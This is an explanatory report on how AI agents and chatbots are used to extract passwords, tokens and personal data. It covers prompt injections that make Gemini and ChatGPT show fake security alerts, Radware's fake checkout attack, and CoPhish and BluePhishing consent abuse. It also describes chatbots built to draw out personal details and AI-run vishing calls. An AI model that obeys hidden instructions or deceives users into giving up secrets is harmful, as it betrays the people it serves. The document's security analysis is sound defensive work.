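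Participants therefore obeyed a small plastic robot about half as often as a man in a lab coat, which is still a lot given that they could have walked away. But the university had put the robot in the experimenter's role, so some participants may have been obeying the researchers through it. A follow-up series supports this reading. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of participants kept working after saying they wanted to stop. The team detected no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggested, based on a correlation, that obedience might be more closely related to the robot's perceived authority.

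In a better-known experiment from the same year, the stakes looked much higher. Robinette and his co-workers at Georgia Tech had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back, rather than the marked door they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including those who had just seen it enter the wrong room.

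The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) speculates that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. This is plausible, because if people had relied on the robot's record, those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier should have hesitated. The robot's label and the situation seem to have outweighed what they had seen.

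Still, the experiment had no unlabelled robot for comparison. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' other doubts: the volunteers were mostly students, may have realised that they were in no danger, and may have followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people had to choose between a robot's directions and a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd.

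Giving a robot more authority can make it less persuasive. Shane Saunderson of the University of Toronto had a humanoid robot called Pepper try to influence people on a series of tasks. In half of them he introduced it as the participant's peer, according to Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* gives the result in its title. This need not contradict the Manitoba experiments, because Saunderson used Pepper to try to change people's answers, while the Manitoba robot told people to carry on with a job they had agreed to do. People may accept orders from a machine whose role includes giving them but resent a machine that acts superior.

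None of these robots was a language model with access to somebody's email. The most useful experiment would keep an AI's request identical, vary only the AI's stated role, and count how many people comply. An experiment on human advisers, reported in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, varied rank separately from how informative the evidence was. Participants played junior doctors and saw earlier diagnoses by colleagues of different ranks. Similar experiments on AI agents seem to be missing. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robot asked people to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire, but the researchers varied its height rather than its role. How much a title like "IT security assistant" adds to compliance is therefore an open question.

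### How an agent borrows authority

Dr Smith needed only a title and a plausible telephone manner to be treated as an authority. An AI agent can claim authority just as easily, and sometimes it has been given real authority.

When an employer installs an assistant, it appears under the company's logo in the company's chat software, so employees reasonably conclude that the company stands behind it. If an outsider hijacks the assistant, the genuine logo remains, but it no longer guarantees that the company would approve of the message. People also trust a vendor's brand, which is why criminals copied Anthropic's for the fake Claude website. A genuine web domain can mislead too, since some attacks run through a service's real login page.

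Job titles imply expertise as well as rank. The title "Security assistant" suggests that the agent knows more about security than the user does, which discourages the user from arguing. Technical language has a similar effect on anyone who can't follow it. Most people cannot tell whether a message that an "OAuth refresh token has been invalidated" is true, false or meaningless. Citations add the authority of whoever wrote the cited work, and they seemed to sway the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study.

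Urgency makes people less likely to check a false claim to authority. Dr Smith's hurry gave the nurses a reason not to ring anyone else. Urgency also fits what people expect of real authorities, since a bank that has detected a fraud would want a quick reply.

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sort such cues into five groups: a trusted identity, urgency, social proof (such as "90% of users have already completed this step"), rewards, and extra steps slipped into a task already under way. They tested the cues on web-browsing agents, not people. The agents did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of cases on average, and in more than 80% under some strategies, including forged identities. The default model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so current agents may well resist better.

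The result matters for people because an agent can pass a forged identity on to them. If an assistant treats an email that falsely claims to come from its owner's bank as genuine, it might tell the owner, "Your bank needs you to confirm your details." The owner may then count the bank's authority and the assistant's apparent judgement as two separate reasons to comply, although both rest on the same false email.

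### Human-like manner

People apply social habits to machines even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves made this idea well known in the 1990s, and researchers usually call it "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if being polite to it. Saunderson similarly says that when robots present themselves as human-like, "we tend to play along".

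*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites studies in which politeness, a human-like face and speech increased people's trust in robots. People can judge a human adviser's competence a little from their manner, since a nervous or evasive clerk may not know how to help and a calm one has often dealt with the problem before. Manner is a much weaker sign of competence in a language model. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that developers can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of competence. A model's reassuring tone therefore gives users almost no reason to believe its advice.

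It is less clear whether a human-like manner also makes people obey. Geiskkovitch and colleagues detected no effect of the robot's body, and in the first Manitoba experiment people obeyed the human-like robot much less than they obeyed the human. One possible reason is that refusing a machine is much less awkward than refusing a person face to face. Refusing might feel more awkward with an assistant that someone has talked to every day for months, but none of these experiments tested that.

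### How far AI can change minds

The largest recent experiments on AI's influence over people concern persuasion, in which a person changes their opinion or chooses to act after hearing arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

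In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People also rated this slower version as more human-like, so the AI's persuasiveness evidently didn't come from sounding human. Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

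*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a much smaller effect in ordinary use. In this field experiment, which ran from June to October 2026, 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The open conversation moved support for a specific proposal by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero, but had a small effect on a broader three-question scale.

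This is partly because the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise its message, and 40% of its users never saw it. But even those who did were persuaded far less than people who had the open conversation, so a passing remark is apparently a weak argument. Users found it far more obvious that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it still succeeded, so recognising an attempt at influence offers little protection against it.

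Neither experiment measured whether people obey a request for a secret. People can obey without changing their minds. Hofling's nurses needed no argument for giving Astroten, and an employee who reads out a code to "IT" may hold the same opinions afterwards. Obedience also doesn't need to last as long as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked again, typically ten months later. That decline is a serious limitation for a political campaign, but it doesn't affect a thief who needs a one-time code for a minute or so.

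Velez and colleagues' chatbot was held back by a shortage of openings, because universal basic income seldom comes up when someone is planning a holiday. An attacker would probably also have less trouble finding an opening, because a request to sign in again is a normal part of using an agent that handles email and bookings.

The donations are the closest match to handing over a secret, because people actually gave something up. But they gave at most £1 that they had just received, to a well-known charity, and no employer or bank had warned them against it. This suggests passwords would be harder to get. However, a donor knows the money is gone, while somebody who "verifies" an account thinks they are protecting their own property, which could make the request easier to accept. Neither experiment compared an AI that spoke for a bank or an employer with one that did not, so their figures can't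 be used to estimate how often people would hand over a password.

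## How do agents obtain passwords and access tokens from people?

Security training teaches people to be suspicious of any request for a password. That works best when legitimate requests are rare, but AI agents have made them common. An assistant can't answer email without access to a mailbox, or book a train without an account to pay from, so setting one up usually means signing in, connecting accounts and sometimes pasting in an API key. People who have done this for several assistants have little reason to hesitate when they set up another.

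Professionals have the same difficulty. Graeber's *ChatGPT in your inbox* describes a hypothetical attack that uses ChatGPT to get into an employee's work email. VPN Central's *OAuth Consent Attacks in Entra ID* describes a real event on 2 December 2025, when an employee gave ChatGPT permission to read their mail. Graeber's firm, Red Canary, traced the event through audit logs. The permission was legitimate, but it matched the pattern of real attacks.

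A request for access is weak evidence of fraud. Who will receive the password or token matters more, and an attacker can hide that by hijacking an assistant the person already uses, building a malicious one on a reputable company's site, applying to an organisation for access as an agent, or distributing a counterfeit of a well-known product. Researchers have demonstrated the first three, but there is good evidence that criminals already operate on a large scale only for counterfeits.

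### A false warning in the assistant's own window

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published on 10 July, describes a tested version of the mail example. A researcher found a way to plant a warning in Gemini, Google's assistant, and reported it to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that Figueroa manages and that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. The attacker hides instructions in an email, for instance as white text on a white background, so the recipient sees an ordinary message. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini follows the hidden instructions and adds a security alert that looks as if Google wrote it.

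In 0DIN's example, the alert said that the reader's password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* explains that the victim would call the number and tell the attacker the password. An attacker who uses a phone number doesn't need a fake login page or a link that a filter might block. The Startup Daily reporter also got Gemini to include links to phishing sites.

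This was a demonstration, and Google said it was adding defences and had seen no evidence of the method in real attacks, according to TechBriefly (2025). A careful reader could have noticed that the alert was about their own account, while the email it supposedly summarised was about something else. Google has no reason to put an account warning in the summary of a stranger's message.

Andi Ahmeti of the security firm Permiso published and named the ChatGPhish method on 29 May 2026. Unlike the Gemini method, it doesn't require the attacker to email the victim. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) explains that when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a webpage, the chat window displayed the page's links and images as live, clickable items. Anyone who controlled a public webpage could place a fake OpenAI security alert, with a phishing link, inside ChatGPT's answer. The attacker could also insert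 a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone and away from the protections on a work computer.

OpenAI marked Permiso's first submission "Not Reproducible". eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* found no sign of a fix after a second submission and a follow-up request. But The Register, a news site, reproduced the behaviour on the day Ahmeti published it, so OpenAI's verdict was probably wrong.

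eWeek advises people to avoid asking ChatGPT to summarise webpages at all. Gridinsoft's *ChatGPhish AI Summary Phish* recommends continuing to use summaries for reading, but not trusting the links, QR codes or security alerts inside them. Gridinsoft's advice seems more sensible, because reading a false alert does no harm until the user clicks, scans or signs in.

Both methods insert a ready-made alert. In *The AI Is the Phisher*, the security firm Radware instead had the assistant build a fake page to suit whatever the user was doing. The researchers hid instructions in a shared document or an email. When a user then asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon, the assistant replied that the answer was ready and gave a link, which downloaded a file. When opened, the file displayed an Amazon-style checkout that asked for an email address, a password, a shipping address and card details,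 and sent whatever the user typed to the researchers' server.

Earlier attacks on assistants mostly took information that the assistant already held. Radware's checkout page collects a password that the assistant never had, so limiting the assistant's access to stored data would not have protected the password. In a second version of the attack, the file sent out personal details from the assistant's memory or connected accounts as soon as the user opened it. In Radware's tests, these details included a home address and the times when the user usually went to a café.

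Radware demonstrated the attack on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. It reported the problem to Microsoft on 16 January 2026, and Microsoft passed the findings to its product team. Radware reported it to OpenAI on 31 January through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such submissions, and Bugcrowd classified the report as "Not Applicable" four days later. OpenAI argued that Radware had not shown how the attack differed from persuading someone to open a malicious file. Radware replied, much as Li and colleagues argue, that the user is waiting for an answer and trusts the assistant. In later tests, the attack no longer worked on either product.

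OpenAI had a point about how the attack works, because the user still has to download a file, open it and type in a password. The browser also shows the file's location on the user's computer instead of Amazon's address, which an attentive shopper could notice. Radware's reply concerns how likely people are to take those steps, but Radware tested two assistants and no shoppers, so its experiment can't show how much the assistant's involvement helps the attacker.

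### What a person gives away by clicking "Accept"

Attackers use false alerts and checkout pages to steal passwords. They can also get into an account without a password by obtaining a consent grant, which is a user's click allowing an application to act on their account. Most large services handle these permissions through a standard called OAuth (Open Authorization).

Suppose an employee wants to connect a new scheduling assistant to her Microsoft work account. The assistant's maker has registered it with Microsoft and listed the permissions it needs. She follows a link to Microsoft's own site and signs in with her password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone. Microsoft then shows her a consent screen with the assistant's name and those permissions. If she clicks "Accept", Microsoft issues an access token that carries the permissions and sends it to an address the maker has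 chosen. The assistant can now read her calendar without its maker ever having seen her password.

Approving a consent request is safer than giving a password to every program that needs one, as people once did. But a criminal who has registered an application can gain access the same way. Microsoft (2025) describes attackers emailing people links to consent requests, a technique it calls OAuth consent phishing.

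A strong password makes it harder for someone else to log in as the employee, and a second factor helps even if that person has learned the password. In a consent attack, the employee signs in herself on the real site, and both checks correctly confirm that she owns the account. The attacker obtains her permission, which the login wasn't designed to protect.

Adversary-in-the-middle phishing also gets past many second factors. It uses a fake login page that passes what the victim types to the real one and keeps the session token that comes back. The victim could in principle notice that the address is wrong, unlike in a consent attack, where the login page has the correct address.

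One of the permissions in the ChatGPT case was "offline_access", which lets an application keep renewing its access when the user is away. Changing the password does not by itself delete this permission, so a victim who does only that may wrongly believe the account is safe.

An access token carries only the permissions that the user approved, so an application with permission only to read a calendar cannot send email. The damage from a careless click therefore depends on which permissions the consent screen lists.

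### CoPhish from the user's side

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (20 October 2025) describes a consent attack that uses a chatbot hosted on Microsoft's own site. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build chatbots, which Microsoft calls agents, and share them through a web link. Datadog's researchers built a malicious one and used it to attack a test account. Their demonstration shows what an employee would see at each step and what they could check.

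An employee receives a link, perhaps in an email or a chat message. She checks the address, as she was trained to do, and finds that it really belongs to Microsoft. This falsely reassures her about a page whose content a stranger wrote. The name Copilot Studio in the address would warn someone who knew that outsiders can publish there, but few employees are likely to know that. She would learn more by asking why she received the link and whether the sender can confirm it by phone.

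The page has a "Login" button and looks much like Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. The visible difference is an icon for Microsoft Power Platform, the product family that includes Copilot Studio. The icon is a poor warning sign because Power Platform is also a genuine Microsoft name.

The button takes her to a request for consent. The agent's builder can make it lead anywhere, including to a fake login page, so she should check the address again after clicking. In the consent version of the attack, she won't find anything wrong this time either, because the consent screen belongs to Microsoft, and if she has to sign in first, she does so on Microsoft's real page.

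Every address so far has been genuine, so her best chance to notice that something is wrong is to compare the permissions on the consent screen with what she wanted the chatbot to do. In one of Datadog's tests, an unverified application asked for permission to read and change the user's email, send email in the user's name, and read and change notes in OneNote. A chatbot that answers questions about the company's holiday policy needs none of these permissions.

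That comparison fails if the attacker presents the chatbot as an email assistant, because a real one would also need to read and send her mail. She would have to find out who made the application and whether her employer had approved it, which probably means asking the IT department.

After the employee clicks "Accept", another page shows her a number and asks her to type it into the chat. This is a standard part of signing in to a Copilot Studio agent, although it looks like fraud because banks and employers tell people never to pass on a code. She would be right to stop here, but legitimate agents also require this step, so if she has used them before, she has already learned to ignore the warning sign.

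The agent now has her token and can answer her questions normally. It also sends the token to the attacker without notifying her. Copilot Studio sends it from Microsoft's servers, so her computer's network traffic contains no connection to the attacker. She has nothing left to check, but her employer could still find the consent by checking its audit logs.

Microsoft had been restricting consent before Datadog published. In 2020, it introduced a setting that let organisations stop users from approving unverified applications from outside the organisation. In July 2025, a new default stopped ordinary users from granting access to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but they could still give applications registered inside their own organisation access to email, chats and calendars. Microsoft then announced a change for late October 2025 that would stop users from granting this access too, though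 they could still grant access to OneNote.

Under the default settings, an outsider could therefore not have used CoPhish to take an ordinary employee's email even in mid-October, because the attacker needed an account inside the organisation to register the application. An attacker who had one could use CoPhish to spread from one colleague to another, at least until Microsoft's late-October change.

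Administrators who manage applications are more exposed because the consent policy does not restrict them. An attacker with no existing access to the organisation can ask them to approve any permission that lets an application act for a user. Datadog expected this to remain possible after the October change. Administrators are fewer and probably more careful than other employees, but one mistaken approval by an administrator can expose much more than one by another employee.

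### An agent that applies for access

In a CoPhish attack, the attacker uses an agent to obtain a person's token, while in a BluePhishing attack, the attacker asks an organisation to admit the agent itself. *BluePhishing*, published by the security firm Proofpoint in November 2026, is about Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own accounts in a company's cloud. Proofpoint says the system closely mirrors Microsoft's older one for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways.

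A company that uses Entra Agent ID creates each agent's account from a template called a blueprint. In *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian account of the research, Antipov (2026) describes how an attacker prepares a blueprint in their own cloud and sends someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's genuine approval screen. An ordinary employee can approve access only within their own permissions, while an administrator can approve it for the whole organisation.

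After that one approval, the attacker can create up to 250 agent accounts inside the company without stealing a password. Proofpoint found that the blueprint automatically receives the right to create them and that the company cannot remove this right, although it can control the original consent. In the tests, some permissions the new agents inherited did not appear in Microsoft's administration tools. A second factor on employees' accounts would not stop these agents, because they sign in with a secret belonging to the attacker's blueprint.

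Another firm, Compass Security, had demonstrated much the same attack in tests in May 2026. The administrator in its example saw consent prompts for an agent called "SuperFreeAI". Compass also tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent account. Microsoft's system blocked 97 and allowed the other 944, including six that Compass considers dangerous. One allowed permission could be used to do much the same damage as a blocked one, so administrators can't assume that Microsoft blocks every harmful permission.

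According to Microsoft's documentation, the administrator can see the permissions an agent declares during the consent review. Compass recommends checking them along with the publisher and the business purpose. A name like SuperFreeAI might make an administrator suspicious, but an attacker can choose a more ordinary one.

Proofpoint warned Microsoft before publishing and has found no evidence that anyone has used BluePhishing in a real attack. Antipov reports no fix, but notes that Microsoft planned in November 2026 to let ordinary users create blueprints by default, which could give attackers more opportunities. That change would mainly help an intruder who already controls an employee's account, since an outsider can build a blueprint in their own cloud without it.

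eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) says that researchers demonstrated the attack, but the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, attributes it to criminals. A count of real crimes based on headlines would therefore include BluePhishing.

### Counterfeit assistants

Criminals can also steal credentials without using consent screens, by persuading people to install malicious software. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026), published on 28 October, describes an analysis by ANY.RUN, a company that lets customers safely open suspicious files and links on an isolated computer, called a sandbox. ANY.RUN linked 1,258 public sandbox sessions to campaigns that imitated popular AI tools. Fake downloads of ChatGPT and Claude, and fake guides to setting them up, stole company logins and browser session data. With a stolen session, a thief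 can often get into an account without the password or the second authentication factor.

These were real attacks, but 1,258 is the number of sessions, not victims. Several people may have submitted the same file. Those who submitted files were suspicious enough to test them, so the figure leaves out everyone who installed a fake assistant without suspecting anything.

The security company Kaspersky counted more than 92,000 malware attacks disguised as AI services between January and May 2026, according to Dawn's *Fake AI apps become top malware lure, says report* (2026). Fake versions of ChatGPT made up 49% of them, and fake versions of Claude and Gemini 18% each. Kaspersky also found more than 15,000 samples of malware posing as agents, including copies of OpenClaw. Another security firm, Sophos, reviewed 38 incidents and found that Claude was the most common lure, appearing in 26, according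 to Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*. Each company sees only its own customers and cases, so these figures are weak evidence of which brand is impersonated most.

Many of the Sophos incidents involved a polished installation guide with instructions to copy and run a command that installed malware. Such instructions would once have seemed odd on a website, but some real AI tools are installed this way. Users can check whether the guide is on the tool maker's own site by typing the site's address rather than following an advertisement.

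Even a genuine address shows only which company hosts a page, not who wrote it, because ChatGPT and Claude, like Copilot Studio, let users publish material. Sophos found attackers placing lures in shared conversations on the real ChatGPT site. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* that criminals had used Claude's site in a similar way.

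Criminals sometimes advertise a fake AI agent to steal passwords. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, describes a campaign that HP caught between April and June 2026. A website offered an agent that would trade cryptocurrency around the clock, with a name similar to that of a well-known assistant. The download replaced the victim's wallet, a browser add-on that controls access to their money, with a copy. When the victim typed their password into what looked like the usual unlock screen, the copy sent it to the attackers, so the promised agent didn't have to ask for it.

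VPN Central's *Hackers are using ChatGPT, Claude, and DeepSeek brands to steal credentials* summarises a June 2026 Microsoft report, which found that criminals were combining the names of AI companies with older methods, such as urgent account warnings and fake payment pages. The campaigns do not show that anyone had broken into the AI services, so OpenAI and Anthropic have little to fix in most of these cases.

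### Have criminals used the other methods?

Criminals and spies were using consent phishing before AI agents became common. After Proofpoint reported a campaign, Microsoft (2023) disabled one attacker's applications and tightened the vetting in its partner programme. DeJesus, in *Microsoft Entra ID OAuth Phishing and Detections*, cites research by the security firm Volexity, which attributed a campaign against non-governmental organisations to a Russian group. Those attackers abused Microsoft's own trusted applications, so checking the publisher would not have exposed them.

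In one such campaign, in early 2025, Proofpoint found that more than two dozen users in over 20 organisations had authorised malicious applications, some of which posed as products such as Adobe's. It could confirm only five account takeovers, and it considers the success rate low. But the applications requested few permissions and served mainly as lures, so the attackers also needed victims to enter a password on a phishing page. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks succeed when the application asks for full access to email, as Datadog's did.

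Attackers also combine these techniques. In September, Microsoft (2026) described real attacks in which employees received text messages about setting up a passkey, a way to log in without a password. The passkey was usually a pretext. Some victims reached a fake page that captured their login and session token. Others went through a process meant for signing in on another device and unknowingly authorised the attacker's access.

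None of these cases involved a hijacked assistant or a malicious Copilot Studio agent. Google says there is no evidence of real use in the case of Gemini, and Proofpoint says the same about BluePhishing, but the companies can report only what they have detected. Detection may well be poor, because a CoPhish victim's computer has no record of the theft, and Microsoft notes that an employee who opens a phishing link on a personal phone may leave investigators very little evidence.

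A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that most criminals probably have little reason to give up fake download pages as long as those pages bring in passwords. Planting a warning in an assistant's summary takes some skill, and the method can stop working whenever the maker updates the product, as happened with Radware's method. A fake download page is easier to make and doesn't depend on how a particular model behaves.

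## How much will people tell an agent that sets out to extract information?

Unlike a false warning or a fake checkout page, which asks for a secret once, a chatbot built to collect information can ask many times while it helps with something else. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how people respond to such a chatbot in a randomised trial with 502 participants.

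### Twelve chatbots

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each talked to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of four strategies and three language models. The harmless bot had ordinary instructions. The direct bot openly asked for personal details throughout the conversation. The user-benefit bot answered the person's question before asking for anything. The reciprocal bot did the same, and also sympathised, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and promised confidentiality. It relied on reciprocity, people's tendency to return what they receive, including confidences.

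Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they could talk about anything they liked. Afterwards, the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

A separate language model measured disclosure by searching each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and counting the items it found. A researcher coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with the model's (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The count gives a hobby the same weight as a health condition, and it includes false answers.

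### What people disclosed

Most people told the harmless bot almost nothing about themselves, while all three malicious bots collected significantly more. The direct and user-benefit bots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, followed by the reciprocal bot. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit bot to collect the most. But the direct bot answered the person's question before asking for details in 54% of its conversations, without being instructed to, so the two strategies were less distinct than planned.

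People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. Fewer mentioned their income or health.

The researchers also showed 50 new people a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for optional details. Only 12 (24%) filled in anything, whereas 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit bot running on the largest model, and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal bot on the same model. Zhan and colleagues chose these two bots because they had been the most successful. They also recruited the form group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the form or a bot. The gap is still too large for these choices to explain much of it.

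A second comparison in the paper is misleading because it uses a different measure for each group. The main text reports that more than 80% of chatbot users responded to every request for personal data, compared with 6% of people given the form. According to the appendix, users answered an average of 84% of one bot's questions and 88% of the other's, whereas the 6% is the share of people who completed every field of the form. Only three people did so, and all three gave false information.

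A form shows all its requests at once, next to a button for continuing without answering. In a conversation, the bot asks one question at a time, and each seems relevant to the advice the person wants, so refusing is probably more awkward. One participant asked the reciprocal bot for honeymoon advice and ended up telling it how old the couple were when they met, when they would marry and that the participant's mother opposed the match. Some websites ask for facts like these in security questions.

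### Why an attacker might ask nicely

The blunt bots collected more information but also caused more discomfort, which participants expressed in 34% of conversations with the direct bot and 19% of those with the user-benefit bot. One participant said it felt like being "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal bot, and participants trusted it about as much as the harmless one, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

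Participants also lied less to the reciprocal bot than to the direct or user-benefit bots. The researchers compared what a sample of participants had told the bots with Prolific's records. In 57 of the 61 cases they could check, participants had truthfully reported whether they gave false details. Of the 40 confirmed to have given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit bot, four to the reciprocal bot and three to the harmless one.

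A criminal who sells personal data in bulk might still choose the direct bot. But someone who wants to impersonate a customer to a bank needs the correct date of birth, so a list with an unknown share of false answers is much less useful. False answers are less of a problem with passwords, because a thief can test one by trying to log in. The main drawback of asking for passwords bluntly is that it alerts the user, who may leave, change the password or warn colleagues. A user who feels comfortable is more likely to come back, so the attacker can save the important request for later.

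Zhan and colleagues studied single conversations, so they could not test that last step. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people texted for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four, so the size of the agent's advantage is very uncertain. Because participants thought the agent was a person, the result is evidence about friendship rather than trust in an assistant.

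Manipulation through sympathy is also hard for safety filters to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran conversations from romance scams through three popular filters. The filters flagged none of the conversations, probably because a comforting message looks harmless on its own.

### How far the results reach

The most serious limitation of Zhan and colleagues' trial is that its results may not apply to passwords. People routinely tell strangers their age and hobbies, but employers and banks have spent decades telling them never to share a password. Participants may also have been unusually open because they earned about $4 for 20 minutes and knew that researchers were running the study. But many gave the bots false details even though Prolific already had the correct ones, so they still cared about privacy.

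The models were small even at the time and are now far behind the best ones. The largest, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected more than the other two without seeming riskier or less trustworthy. This was partly because it was more persistent. The smallest model often stopped asking after two or three exchanges, while the largest sometimes asked several questions at once, which annoyed people. A newer model would probably follow its instructions more reliably and so might collect more still, but the trial doesn't show that it would be better at getting an answer to any particular question.

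There seems to be no published replication with current models, and no experiment in which an assistant asks its regular users for their real passwords. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically because the researchers would be creating the danger they wanted to study. The closest substitute is a telephone experiment with invented passwords.

### AI callers

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI system for voice phishing, or "vishing", that makes phone calls and holds a conversation. They paid 240 people to play the secretary of a fictitious company and gave them a page of company information, some of it confidential. Each person took three calls, one of which was an attack. The attacker asked for the secretary's username and password while posing as IT support, a social security number while posing as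 the personnel department, or the chief executive's direct number while posing as a business partner.

In total, 124 people (52%) gave up the secret. Judging by the breakdown of failed calls, 35 of the 80 people "IT support" called (44%) told it the password. More people gave out the chief executive's number (49 of 80).

The researchers also varied how strongly they warned people about confidential information. With no warning, 14 of 20 people gave the password. With the strongest warning, people learned that callers had already deceived the company and that protecting its information was their responsibility, and six of 20 still gave the password. Those groups are small, but the trend was clear across all three secrets, with disclosure falling from 77% to 33%.

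Many of the people who kept the secret did not accuse the caller of anything. In 48 of the 116 unsuccessful calls, the secretary put off the request, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, and the AI hung up.

Many participants evidently gave a company secret to a caller they suspected was a bot. When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges, though people may exaggerate such things afterwards.

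The secretaries revealed these secrets aloud, which makes the experiment more relevant to credential theft than any count of clicks. But they had nothing of their own to lose, and their job was to be helpful on the phone. Figueiredo and colleagues didn't test human callers, so they can't say whether the AI did better or worse than a person would. Their system used GPT-4 Turbo and often paused for about two seconds before replying, a delay that newer voice systems have largely overcome.

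Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, compared AI with human voices, but they measured only what people said they would do. They asked 4,100 American adults to listen to a recorded call, or read a transcript, and say whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. The rate reached 36% when a scammer used a cloned voice to pose as a sister in distress. It was much lower when the caller claimed to be from Mastercard or Gmail support, and the reported odds imply roughly 10% for the Mastercard call. People rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones.

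The 10% rate for account-security calls is far below the 44% of secretaries who told "IT support" a password. Neither figure is a good estimate of how real bank customers would respond to a call. People listening to a recording have time to be sensible, and they may overestimate their own caution, as most readers of Hofling's hospital scenario probably did. The secretaries were protecting an invented password for a fictional company.

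Both teams found that AI makes such calls cheap. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful call between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well the victim had been warned. Heiding and colleagues calculate that human callers would lose money at American wages, while several of the AI voices would make a small profit. They consider the low cost of AI calls a greater danger than any special persuasive skill.

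### AI-written emails

With email, researchers usually count clicks on a link. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about persuasion. A year later the gap had apparently closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2024, describes an experiment that divided 101 people into four groups. Spear phishing means tailoring the message to its recipient. An AI tool researched each person online and wrote the email by itself. Its emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts. AI emails that a human had improved reached 56%, and ordinary scam emails 12%.

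With about 25 people in each group, the experiment can show that tailored emails beat ordinary scams, but it cannot rule out a sizeable difference between AI and human experts. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in a much larger field experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular security training. Of 3,310 people sent an email that AI had tailored to them, 10.0% clicked. A senior researcher, who spent seven minutes on each email, got clicks from 24 of 99 people (24%). Generic emails had the lowest click rates, at 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did.

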